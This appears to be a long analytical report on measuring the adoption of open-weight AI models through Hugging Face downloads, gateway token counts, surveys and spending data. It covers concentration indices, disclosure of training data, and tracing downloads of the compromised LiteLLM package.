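*Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, summarises Korean press reports of the study. According to the article, accounts based in South Korea published 1,845 models on the Hub between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3 per cent used a Chinese base model, 35.9 per cent an American one and 14.9 per cent a South Korean one.

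| Base model of new South Korean releases | 2023 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.2% | 49.3% |
| American | 79.5% | 35.9% |

Most of the change is recent, as the Chinese share was still only 22 per cent in 2025. South Korean developers who build on Chinese models depend almost entirely on Alibaba. Its Qwen models were the base for 864 of the new releases, which is about 95 per cent of those with a Chinese base and 46.8 per cent of the total.

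This measure avoids several problems with download counts. It doesn't rise when a test system loads Qwen 500 times a day or when a script inflates the count. But it gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model that a bank uses every day. It also depends on knowing each model's parent, presumably from the same tags that uploaders fill in themselves.

The three shares add up to 100 per cent, apart from rounding, which leaves no share for models built on French ones such as Mistral's or for models whose parent is unknown. The study may have left such models out, in which case 49.3 per cent is a share of the models it could classify, not of all those South Koreans published. Ma's article also doesn't explain how the study identified accounts as South Korean, which is hard to do for individual users.

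South Korea may rely on Chinese models less than other countries do. Lambert and Brand found that 70 per cent of new derivatives worldwide in February 2026 had a Chinese base model. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Lambert and Brand exclude conversions to formats such as GGUF and the Korean study may include them.

Companies that use a model without publishing their own version don't appear in either count. Ma cites a South Korean start-up that mainly runs Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek in its busiest services, where operating costs matter most. If it keeps its adapted models private, it adds nothing to the 49.3 per cent, however many customers it serves.

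## Measuring concentration, adoption and disclosure

Crediting each download to a model, developer or country produces a long list of shares. Economists have two standard measures for summarizing such a list in one number. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) depends mainly on the largest suppliers, while the Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole list. Longpre and colleagues use both to describe the Hub, and the two can give very different impressions of the same downloads.

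### The HHI and the Gini coefficient

To calculate the HHI, an analyst squares each supplier's share and adds up the results. If the shares s₁ to sₙ of n suppliers add up to 1, then

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

The index is 1 when one supplier has the entire share and 1/n when n suppliers have equal shares. Squaring the shares gives large suppliers more weight. One supplier with 40 per cent adds 0.16 to the index, while forty suppliers with 1 per cent each add a total of 0.004. Many publications use percentages instead of fractions, so their index runs up to 10,000.

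For the Gini coefficient, the analyst sorts the shares from smallest to largest and multiplies each by its rank:

G = [2 × (1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + n·sₙ) − (n + 1)] / n.

The result is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one supplier among very many has everything. Four invented cases show how the two measures differ.

| Suppliers | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Two with 50% each | 0.50 | 0 |
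| A hundred with 1% each | 0.01 | 0 |
| Four with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| The same four, plus 96 with no downloads | 0.30 | 0.97 |

The Gini coefficient is zero whether there are two equal suppliers or a hundred, although users have far more choice with a hundred. The last two rows matter more for the Hub, where anyone can upload a model for free. Adding 96 unused uploads raises the Gini coefficient from 0.25 to 0.97, although the original four suppliers keep all their downloads. The HHI stays the same, so it is the better measure of how much users depend on the largest suppliers. A Gini coefficient means little unless the reader knows which models it includes.

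### Regional totals and yearly downloads

Lambert and Brand publish download totals by region for their list of leading language models. In March 2025 China had 28.6 per cent of the total, the United States 52.2 per cent and Europe 19.2 per cent, so

HHI = 0.286² + 0.522² + 0.192² = 0.39.

The same calculation works for the total a year later and for the downloads added in between.

| Downloads (millions) | China | United States | Europe | HHI |
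|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total by March 2025 | 97 | 177 | 65 | 0.39 |
| Total by March 2026 | 1,150 | 723 | 163 | 0.45 |
| Added during the year | 1,053 | 546 | 98 | 0.49 |

The March 2026 total is a stock, meaning that it includes every download since November 2023. About a sixth of those downloads date from before March 2025, when the United States was ahead, so the total looks more balanced than the past year was. China had 56 per cent of the stock but 62 per cent of the flow, meaning the downloads added during the year.

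A stock also responds slowly to change. If the number of downloads and the way they were divided stayed the same the next year, the HHI of the stock would rise only to 0.47. The stock is useful for estimating how many copies may be in circulation, but an analyst who wants to know what people are choosing now should use the flow.

With only three regions, the HHI can't fall below 0.33, so these values would look alarmingly high beside an index calculated for dozens of companies, even if the three regions were nearly equal. The index also doesn't show which region leads. If China and the United States had swapped totals in March 2025, it would still have been 0.39.

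### Concentration on the Hub since 2020

Longpre and colleagues find that concentration across the whole Hub was high before late 2022, fell as image generators spread, and rose again in 2025. In the early years, the 100 leading developers had more than 90 per cent of downloads, and the United States had more than 60 per cent.

The paper reports that the HHI "at the national and developer level" began at around 0.3 and 0.6 in 2021. These values are almost certainly in the wrong order, and should be 0.6 for countries and 0.3 for developers. An HHI can never exceed the largest share, so a developer index of 0.6 would require one developer with at least 60 per cent of downloads. According to the paper, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had only 40 to 60 per cent.

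The release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 changed who supplied models. Models of its type rose from less than 1 per cent of downloads to 20 per cent within a year. Thousands of people, many working alone or in online groups, made small adapters for it, often to reproduce a particular artistic style. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 per cent to more than half.

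Longpre and colleagues link the rise in 2025 to Chinese developers, because DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14 per cent of downloads of recent models. Their published ranking allows a rough check. The squared shares of the ten leading developers sum to 0.046. No other developer has more than 2.2 per cent, so the rest can add at most about 0.010. The HHI for the year to August 2025 was therefore between 0.046 and 0.057. About 20 developers with equal shares would produce the same figure, so if concentration is returning, it is rising from a very low level.

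Much of that concentration comes from lmstudio-community, a repackager whose 16.4 per cent share contributes 0.027 to the index, while DeepSeek and Qwen together contribute 0.011. Crediting the makers of the base models instead could shift much of lmstudio-community's contribution to Chinese or American companies. Until somebody publishes that calculation, the ranking is only limited evidence that Chinese developers are consolidating the ecosystem.

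A national index raises a similar problem, because most downloads in the ranking have no known country. If an analyst treats individual users as one "country" and online groups as another, the HHI for the year is 0.23, and three-quarters of it comes from those two categories. Using only downloads with a known country gives 0.32. Both calculations are correct, but a chart that switched between them would show a large change in concentration that never happened.

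### Few popular models, many unused ones

The AI Wire reports that the top 1.5 per cent of repositories receive 99.2 per cent of downloads, which is enough to calculate a minimum Gini coefficient for the whole Hub. If downloads were spread equally within the top group and equally among the remaining repositories, the coefficient would be 0.992 − 0.015 = 0.977. Any differences within either group would make it higher.

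Friedman calculated a coefficient of about 0.78 for the 3,000 most-downloaded models in July 2026. This figure is lower mainly because the sample leaves out the millions of models that hardly anyone downloads. His published shares also show how spread out the use of popular models is.

| Most-downloaded models | Share of the sample's downloads |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 9.1% |
| Top 10 | 24.8% |
| Top 100 | 53.4% |
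| Top 500 | 79.1% |

These shares imply an HHI between about 0.01 and 0.03, which is what 30 to 100 equally popular models would produce, even though the Gini coefficient indicates extreme inequality. The figure of 99.2 per cent therefore mostly reflects the huge number of unused models on the Hub, and the top group still contains about 44,000 repositories.

The number of largely unused models is uncertain. According to theCUBE Research, roughly 85.6 per cent of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 of the 2.96 million models at or above that level. A year earlier, Longpre and colleagues counted 851,000 such models, even after removing repeated requests. Lifetime totals should normally grow, so this number should have risen instead of halving. Owners may have deleted many models, or the two analyses may count downloads differently in a way neither explains.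 Downloads would still be very unequal under either explanation, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

### Comparing models of the same size and age

A ranking by total downloads favours models that are small or have been available for a long time. Lambert and Brand designed the Relative Adoption Metric to correct for both. It divides a model's downloads by those of a successful model of similar size at the same age:

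RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t).

D(m, t) is the number of downloads model m has had t days after release. C₁₀(b, t) is the cutoff for size class b at that age. Lambert and Brand set it at the tenth-highest download total, t days after release, among about 20 of the most-downloaded models in the class. They chose tenth place because one or two extremely popular models can distort an average. There are seven size classes and seven ages, from 7 to 365 days.

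Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that Alibaba released in February 2026, had these scores:

| Days after release | Downloads | Cutoff for models with 1–5 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 166,000 | 24,000 | 6.97 |
| 14 | 751,000 | 84,000 | 8.93 |
| 30 | 2.4 million | 500,000 | 4.80 |
| 60 | 6.3 million | 1.5 million | 4.09 |

The model's downloads kept growing quickly, but its score fell after the second week because the cutoff grew even faster. At 60 days, the model still had about four times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model at that age.

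The adjustment can reverse a comparison based on raw counts. In September 2026, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a website that applies the metric to new releases, gave the Chinese model GLM-5.3 a seven-day score of 3.39. GLM-5.3 then had about 410,000 downloads, more than twice as many as Qwen3.5-4B had after its first week, but its score was half that of Qwen3.5-4B.

A score below 1 means only that a model is behind the tenth-placed model in a very successful group, not that it has failed. A low score soon after release may not last. Lambert and Brand report that DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout the period they monitored, but their ranking from May 2026 places it fourth among the largest models, with 16 million downloads. Its downloads may have jumped after the last score, or the two results may cover different files.

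The comparison group also changes with model age, because only models with a long enough history count toward the later cutoffs. This can make a later cutoff lower than an earlier one, in which case Lambert and Brand keep the earlier figure. A fall in a model's score may therefore partly reflect a change in the comparison group.

Size classes are another source of error. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters at a time, so they need less computation than their total size suggests. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at once. Lambert and Brand classify it by the total, so they compare it with models that need much more computation for each answer. That probably helped it reach a score of 10.44 in its first week.

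The metric still uses raw download counts, so a high value can reflect either a popular launch or a test system that downloads the model repeatedly. It is most useful for spotting releases that deserve a closer look. A security agency could use it to notice that a very large model is spreading unusually fast, long before it appears in any list of the most-downloaded models.

### How much training data developers disclose

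Downloads can also show what kinds of models people use. Suppose nine models with 100 downloads each publish their training data, and a tenth with 9,100 downloads doesn't. Ninety per cent of the models disclose their data, but they receive only 9 per cent of the downloads. In general, the download-weighted share is

S = (d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + dₙxₙ) / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ),

where dᵢ is a model's number of downloads, and xᵢ is 1 if its training data is available and 0 if it isn't.

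Longpre and colleagues used this method to measure disclosure among heavily downloaded models.

| Training data | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| Remainder, apparently partial disclosure | 8.8% | 16.9% | 12.7% | 14.2% |

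The share of downloads going to models with available training data has roughly halved, to 39.8 per cent in 2025 according to the paper's table, or 39 per cent according to its text.

These figures come from the 2,875 models that four annotators labelled by hand. Two annotators worked in the United States, one in Serbia and one in Egypt, and all had a background in computer science. For each model, they checked whether the training datasets were fully documented and publicly available, and they discussed uncertain cases in regular meetings. An expert reviewed a sample of their labels and found at least 90 per cent correct in every category, with architecture the least accurate.

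Random errors at that rate can't explain the decline. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, equally often in either direction. If the true share is p, the annotators will measure 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). A measured share of 79.3 per cent then corresponds to a true share of 86.6 per cent, and 39.8 per cent to 37.3 per cent. The real fall would be larger than the measured one, because random errors move both figures towards 50 per cent.

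Errors on individual models could matter more. The expert's review measured the share of correct labels, not the share of downloads with correct labels. In the early years, a few models accounted for a large share of all downloads, so one wrong label on a very popular model could shift the result by several points. Publishing the accuracy rate weighted by downloads would show how serious this risk is.

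During the decline, users moved from older models that sort or search text to newer ones that generate it, and the newer developers disclose less. This shift could lower the overall share even if no developer changed its policy or withdrew data it had once published.

Longpre and colleagues described their results too broadly in the discussion section of their 2025 preprint. They wrote that the share of models disclosing "any information" about training data had fallen to 39 per cent, and that open-weight models now outnumbered open-source ones. Their table shows that about 57 per cent of downloads in 2025 went to models that disclosed at least some information, assuming that all models outside the "not disclosed" category disclosed at least part of it. Because the table measures downloads, it can't show whether there are more open-weight or open-source models. The revised version corrects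 both statements.

Making training data available is not quite the same as being open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source AI, requires "sufficiently detailed information" about the data. A developer could meet that requirement without publishing the data itself, or publish the data and fail another part of the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. This finding is compatible with the download-weighted figure of 39.8 per cent, because Mozilla looked at a small selection of prominent releases, while the download-weighted figure also includes older models and community adaptations.

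The same weighting works for other attributes, such as licensing. Models with no documented licence, and so with unclear terms of use, accounted for 17.3 per cent of downloads up to 2022 and 31.2 per cent in 2025.

The choice of average matters when measuring model size. In 2025, the mean model size per download was 20.8 billion parameters, but the median was 406 million. A small number of huge models accounts for most of the difference. Longpre and colleagues describe the 2025 mean as 17 times the 2020 average, but their table compares 2025 with all earlier years. The mean grew almost a hundredfold from the period up to 2022.

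### From usage share to market power

In their 2025 preprint, Longpre and colleagues wrote of a "fundamental rebalancing of economic power" and possible new "market power" among Chinese developers. They argued that open models need "tools analogous to competition-authority monitoring in other economic sectors" and offered their dashboard as one. In the version under journal review, they replaced "market power" with "usage share" and dropped the comparison with competition authorities, but kept the HHI and the Gini coefficient as summaries of how downloads are distributed.

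The HHI is calculated the same way in both versions, but competition authorities apply it to a defined market, meaning a set of products that customers would accept as substitutes. Downloads from the Hub don't represent such a market because they include language models, image generators and search models, which a company can't substitute for one another.

Download records also leave out closed models, which many users could choose instead. Longpre and colleagues cite research by Nagle and Yue in which closed models account for 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue. Suppose one developer had half of all open-model usage and revenue. It would look dominant in a market limited to open models, adding 0.25 to the HHI. In a market that included closed models, it would have 10 per cent of usage and 2.5 per cent of revenue, and would add only 0.01 to the HHI measured by usage, or about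 0.0006 measured by revenue.

Which developer leads can depend on how narrowly the market is defined. Among the models that Lambert and Brand track, DeepSeek has 47 per cent of downloads of models with at least 250 billion parameters, while Qwen has 44 per cent of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion. To define the market, a competition authority would need evidence from buyers, such as what companies tried before choosing a model and what they would use if it disappeared.

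An authority would also need to know how each developer earns money. Market power usually means that a supplier can raise prices or worsen its terms without losing too many customers. Most open-weight models are free to download, and a developer that has released one under a permissive licence can't start charging people for the copies they already have. Its income may come from elsewhere. The AI Wire reports that AMD and NVIDIA published more new open models in 2026 than anyone else, with over 200 each, to demonstrate their chips. An authority worried about NVIDIA's power would learn more from its chip sales than from downloads of its models.

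A popular developer can keep its position for longer if its users find it hard to switch to another model. Switching appears to be easy for new projects. According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while that of Meta's Llama fell from 44 per cent in August 2024 to 11 per cent. A company that has already built a product may find switching much harder, because it has to test the new model and may have to repeat its own training. Download counts don't show how hard switching is, so an authority would have to ask companies what it would involve.

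Entry also matters, because a supplier with even a very large share has little freedom to mistreat users if new suppliers can attract them quickly. By spring 2026, OpenAI's open-weight models had overtaken Mistral's entire collection in monthly downloads, although Mistral had been releasing models for years. But OpenAI was already rich and famous, so its success is weak evidence about a start-up's chances.

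An authority could still use download figures to decide where to look first. Qwen accounts for 69 per cent of new derivatives, which is a reason to ask what would happen if Alibaba stopped releasing open models or changed its licence, whether or not Alibaba earns anything from them now. An authority can study dependence of this kind before it has defined a market.

Every download in these studies comes from the Hugging Face Hub, so an index calculated from them can't show whether developers and users have a realistic alternative to it. To assess Hugging Face's own position as a host, an authority would need traffic figures from competing hosts such as ModelScope, and evidence of how easily a developer could move its models and users there.

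## Testing download counts against other evidence of use

Nobody can observe every use of an open-weight model, so researchers can only compare download counts with other partial measures. The most common alternative is the number of tokens processed, tokens being the short pieces of text that language models read and write. These figures come from gateways, services that pass requests from apps to whichever company runs the chosen model. OpenRouter is the best-known gateway, and the web-hosting company Vercel runs another.

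| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves out | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens through a gateway | Requests to hosted models, open and closed | Models people run themselves, and requests sent straight to a developer | The gateway |
| New derivatives | Public adaptations of a model | Private adaptations and unmodified use | Uploaders, through Hugging Face |
| Reports from serving software | Running models, including private ones | Anyone who turns reporting off or uses other software | The software's developers |
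| Developer surveys | Any use people remember | How heavily they use each model | Survey firms |
| Company spending | Payments for hosted models | Free models on a company's own hardware | Payment firms |
| Scans of company software | Components inside private products | Companies that don't buy scans | Security firms |

### The claim of a strong correlation

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand concede that downloads are an imperfect measure but say that all available usage data is "strongly correlated" with them. They don't specify which data series they compared or give a correlation coefficient, the usual measure of how closely two sets of numbers move together.

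Their own figures support the claim for countries. Chinese models had 62 per cent of the downloads added in the year to March 2026, 70 per cent of new derivatives in February and 72.7 per cent of the OpenRouter tokens in January. For individual developers, the measures give conflicting results.

| Developer | New downloads | Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | Share of OpenRouter tokens, January 2026 |
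|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 617 million, September 2025 to March 2026 | 69% | Not given, but below DeepSeek's |
| Meta (Llama) | 152 million, September 2025 to March 2026 | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 118 million since July 2025 | 2% at most | 31.1% |

If Chinese models accounted for 70 per cent of derivatives and Qwen alone for 69, DeepSeek and all other Chinese developers together accounted for about 1 per cent, or 2 allowing for rounding. DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter even though very few published adaptations are based on its models.

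Of Llama's 476 million cumulative downloads, 152 million came after the start of September 2025, so the total is not just left over from the years when Llama was more popular. By then, its OpenRouter share had already fallen from 37.4 per cent to zero. OpenRouter supplied data only for the ten open models with the most tokens each month, so the zero means that no Llama model made the top ten. People may still have used several of them. The same limit probably lowers Qwen's recorded share, since its users are spread over dozens of models.

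The pattern has lasted. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that two DeepSeek models held the top two places for five consecutive weeks in October and November. Both models still held those places in early December, when OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* had no Qwen or Llama model in the top ten.

Model size explains much of the disagreement. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Many of these run on an ordinary computer, so their users have little reason to pay a gateway. Very large models need expensive hardware, so most people who want to use one have to run it on somebody else's machines. DeepSeek also leads in downloads of the very largest models, so the two measures agree when small models are excluded.

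Download counts and token use can still differ widely for a large model, because a hosting company needs only one copy to serve all its customers. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, came out in December 2025 and had 27.2 per cent of the OpenRouter tokens by January, without a comparable rise in downloads.

A coefficient would also mean little if Lambert and Brand had calculated it from cumulative totals, because two totals that can only grow will nearly always appear to move together. The invented figures below show how misleading such a coefficient can be.

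| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New downloads | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| New tokens | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Total downloads | 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Total tokens | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 90 |

The totals have a correlation of 0.98. The monthly figures have a correlation of −1, because downloads rise whenever tokens fall.

An analyst could now test properly how closely downloads track use. Interconnects shows Hugging Face and OpenRouter adoption side by side for popular models on its Artifacts Hub, which covers 792 models from the past two years. The analyst could rank models by their new downloads and by their new tokens in one month, then publish the correlation between the rankings separately for small and large models. The correlation may well be much weaker than "strongly correlated" suggests, since even downloads and likes,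 which both come from Hugging Face, are only weakly correlated.

### Whether to trust OpenRouter

Longpre and colleagues looked into OpenRouter's figures but relied on downloads instead. They object that OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users, and that its figures favour models with no API elsewhere. For example, a company that buys access to a model from its usual cloud provider can use that model heavily without sending OpenRouter any requests.

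Nagle and Yue (2025) used OpenRouter's data in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, but they share some of these doubts. They estimate that it covered just under 1 per cent of the market for running language models. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing to use open models, because it is designed for switching between models. But it also misses everyone who runs an open model on their own machine, which would bias the figures against open models.

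These are good reasons not to rely on OpenRouter alone, but it can still help when read beside download counts, because the two measures are distorted by different things. A test system that loads OPT-125M all day adds thousands of downloads without using any OpenRouter tokens, while a program that repeatedly sends the same long document to a hosted model raises only the token count. If a model rises on both measures, neither fault alone can explain both increases.

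Suppose download counts and another measure of use are each right 80 per cent of the time about which of two developers is gaining users, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent. When they agree, they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or about 94 per cent. If their errors always occur together, they are still right only 80 per cent of the time when they agree.

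Errors in Hugging Face and OpenRouter data are probably becoming less independent. According to *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face began sending its users' requests to hosted language models through OpenRouter on 16 November 2026. Attention on the Hub may now directly increase a model's OpenRouter token count. Analysts should mark that date on any chart of OpenRouter data, as they would a change in a counting rule.

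Both companies may also get new owners. Mozilla reports that the payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for roughly $13 billion. Nvidia publishes open-weight models, so it would supply the download counts that others use to compare its models with its rivals'. That makes independent archives and a second measure more valuable, though it doesn't mean Nvidia would alter the counts.

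### Tokens, customers and money

Gateways can report use as tokens, requests, customers or spending, and the results depend on which measure they choose. Coding agents and similar programs use far more tokens than people do because they process their instructions and earlier results again at every step. In OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. By November, agents accounted for 79 per cent of tokens but only 21 per cent of requests. These shares are estimates because OpenRouter identifies agents from patterns in each account's requests.

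DeepSeek's lead doesn't come only from long agent requests. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek also took first place in weekly requests on 3 August 2026, after Google had held it for 51 weeks.

Counting customers gives a different ranking from counting tokens. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), DeepSeek handled a quarter of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, second only to Anthropic. But Vercel's *AI model leaderboards*, which also rank models by the share of teams using them, had no DeepSeek model in the top ten between August and November. The tenth model had 7.0 per cent of teams, so no single DeepSeek model had a larger share. A small number of heavy users probably produce much of DeepSeek's volume. An agency that wants to know how many organisations a flaw could affect should therefore prefer the count of teams.

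Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) shows the same gap for open models as a group. In June 2026 these models accounted for 29 per cent of the gateway's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production.

Vercel's definition of open-weight models can also mislead readers. Its open-weight share covers only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, the four laboratories that serve their own open models at scale. It excludes Qwen, which has more downloads than any of them. A rise in Qwen's downloads therefore wouldn't contradict a fall in Vercel's open-weight share.

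### Surveys, spending and serving software

Surveys can reach people who run models on their own machines. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent of developers used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. These figures exclude developers who used neither, so they don't show how many developers use AI at all.

The survey also found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, so some downloads must come from projects that never reach customers. The survey doesn't show how many, because it records whether developers use open models, not how often they download them. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so a similar survey from an organisation without that interest would be a useful check.

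Spending records avoid errors of memory. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that handles other businesses' spending. Among Ramp customers that paid for AI, the share paying for a platform that hosts open models rose from 4.5 per cent in January 2026 to 6.1 per cent in July.

The survey's 79 per cent and Ramp's 6.1 per cent can both be right. A developer who tries a free model on a laptop counts in the survey, but the developer's employer doesn't count in Ramp's figure because it has nothing to pay. For the same reason, Ramp's figure misses some of the heaviest users, such as a company that runs an open model for a million customers on its own servers.

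Usage data from serving software could show which kinds of model are running on private servers long after the download. vLLM, for example, sends its developers anonymous usage data unless the user turns this off. According to vLLM's documentation, the data includes the type of hardware, the cloud provider and the model's architecture.

However, architecture is a poor guide to who developed a model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B has Llama's architecture, so vLLM's data would group it with Meta's models. Companies with strict security rules are also likely to turn reporting off or block it, and they may be the ones a regulator most wants to know about.

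### Evidence from ordinary software

Researchers have studied popularity measures for ordinary software for much longer than for AI models. In *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019), Zerouali, Mens and colleagues compared nine measures for about 175,000 npm packages, using data from npm, GitHub and Libraries.io, a site that tracks which packages depend on one another. They found that some measures were unrelated, and recommended using several together. A researcher who picks "popular" packages by downloads may therefore study a different group from one who picks by number of dependent projects.

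Dependent projects aren't a perfect standard either, as npm's reward-seeking spam packages showed.

The Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers examined software inside companies instead of using either measure. Security firms scan their customers' products for open-source components, and several shared their results. *Census II of Free and Open Source Software* (2022), which Nagle led, used more than half a million observations from production software at thousands of companies. *Census III* (2024) used more than 12 million observations from over 10,000 companies.

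Census II published eight lists of the 500 most-used packages. It ranked npm packages separately from others, and separated packages that a product used directly from those it relied on through other packages. The distinction between direct and indirect use matters for AI models too, because a company may choose a search tool without knowing which model it contains. A list of directly chosen models would miss that model.

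An analyst could test download counts by comparing a census list with npm's downloads for the same year and looking at the packages whose ranks differ most. The censuses don't include this test. Its result would apply only to companies that pay for scans, and those companies are probably larger and more careful than average.

A census of models would work similarly. The scanner would look for weights files on company servers and compare their hashes with those of files on the Hub. It would find private copies that produce no further downloads, even renamed ones, but it would miss compressed or retrained copies because their hashes would differ. An analyst could use the results to estimate, for each type of model, how many running copies a thousand downloads represent.

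### Closed models

The largest gap in download records is that they omit closed models such as Claude and GPT-6, and no filter or attribution rule can fill it.

Nagle and Yue estimated from daily OpenRouter data for May to September 2025 that closed models had about 80 per cent of tokens and more than 95 per cent of revenue. They estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by its price. Closed models had a larger share of revenue than of tokens because open models' tokens cost, on average, about 16 per cent as much.

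In newer data, open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 31 per cent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a similar change on Vercel's gateway, where their share reached 56 per cent in August.

| Gateway and period | Closed share of tokens | Closed share of spending |
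|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 79% | 96% |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 22% | Nearly 75% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 64% | 91% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 44% | Not given |

The Vercel rows count every model outside its four open-weight laboratories as closed, so they slightly overstate the closed share.

Closed models therefore no longer dominate these gateways by volume, but they still take most of the money. Neither result covers the whole market, because Nagle and Yue excluded subscription chatbots such as ChatGPT, and large companies often buy closed models directly from the developer. This leaves out a great deal of closed use. Local use of open models is also missing, so the true shares could be far from those in any row of the table.

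Download records might show DeepSeek's growth, but without data on closed models, an analyst couldn't tell that DeepSeek took some of its share from a closed competitor, Google. On Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek rose from less than 1 per cent of tokens in April 2026 to a quarter in July, while Google fell from nearly 40 per cent to 11. Among personal assistants, most of the share that Google lost in July went to DeepSeek.

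### Deciding when two measures agree

Measures of use will never match exactly, so an analyst needs to decide in advance how much agreement is enough. Suppose a security agency has time to examine only one developer's models and must choose between Qwen and DeepSeek.

1. **Write down the decision and what would change it.** The agency needs only a ranking, so errors of 20 per cent don't matter unless they reverse the order. If it wanted to estimate how many users to warn, it would need an actual number, and neither downloads nor tokens would provide one.

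2. **Match the models and the period.** The agency should compare new downloads with new tokens for the same models in the same months. If the gateway data includes only the top ten models, the agency should note that a missing model may still have many users.

3. **Look for causes that could affect both measures.** Downloads and derivatives both favour Qwen, but they aren't independent evidence, because both come from the Hub and small models are cheap both to test and to adapt. The agency should treat them as little more than one measure.

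4. **Compare changes over several months.** One week is too short, as Tencent's Hy4 flash showed when it lost 65 per cent of its OpenRouter tokens in a week. A coefficient calculated from a handful of developers is also weak evidence. With five developers, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation of 0.8 or higher about once in 15 times.

5. **Correct for known faults and check the result again.** The agency could leave out the smallest models, which attract the most test traffic, and rank hosted models by requests or customers as well as tokens. If a reasonable correction reverses the order, the measures don't agree well enough to choose a developer.

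6. **If they still disagree, find out which users each one covers.** Averaging the two rankings would hide the most useful information. Qwen's lead in downloads suggests that a flaw in its small models would affect more people who run models themselves, whom the agency would have to reach through public warnings. A flaw in DeepSeek's large models would mostly affect customers of hosting companies, and a few dozen companies could replace the model for all of them. The agency should therefore examine Qwen first if it is more worried about copies that nobody can recall.

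## Tracing harmful, vulnerable or withdrawn releases

People sometimes download a release before anyone discovers that it is infected, faulty or abusive. The agency responding needs to know how many copies were downloaded, who might have them and whether users are moving to something safer. It can estimate this from download records in six steps.

1. List the affected files and every place that offered them, including mirrors, converted copies and derivatives.
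2. Establish when each copy appeared and when people could no longer download it.
3. Add up the downloads of those files in that period.
4. Subtract requests that could not have exposed anyone.
5. Convert the remaining downloads into a range for the number of people, machines or organisations exposed.
6. Compare downloads of the bad version and the repaired one over the following months.

### The infected versions of LiteLLM

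LiteLLM is a free Python package that connects programs to many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions on PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that stole passwords and access keys. PyPI's request records are public, so outsiders could count the downloads.

According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, 2,337 other packages on PyPI depend on LiteLLM, and 88 per cent of them would have accepted an infected version. A developer could therefore install the malware without knowing that LiteLLM was involved. LiteLLM's download count already includes these indirect installations, because they fetch the same file from PyPI. But on the Hub, a repackager's copy has its own counter, so an analyst would have to find the copy and add its downloads.

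Estimates of how long the infected versions were available differ widely.

| Source | Period | Downloads of infected versions |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

FutureSearch counted from 10:39 UTC, when the first infected version appeared, to 11:25, when it believed PyPI had blocked both. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, 33 minutes past the end of FutureSearch's count. PyPI did the blocking, so its times are more likely to be right. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the period as about 40 minutes, while eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) mentions a Google investigation that put it at more than six hours.

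The two download counts are consistent because they cover different periods. FutureSearch's figure works out at about 1,020 downloads a minute. The other 72,000 downloads would have come over the next 106 minutes, at about 680 a minute. FutureSearch could have avoided the error by extending its query until the downloads stopped.

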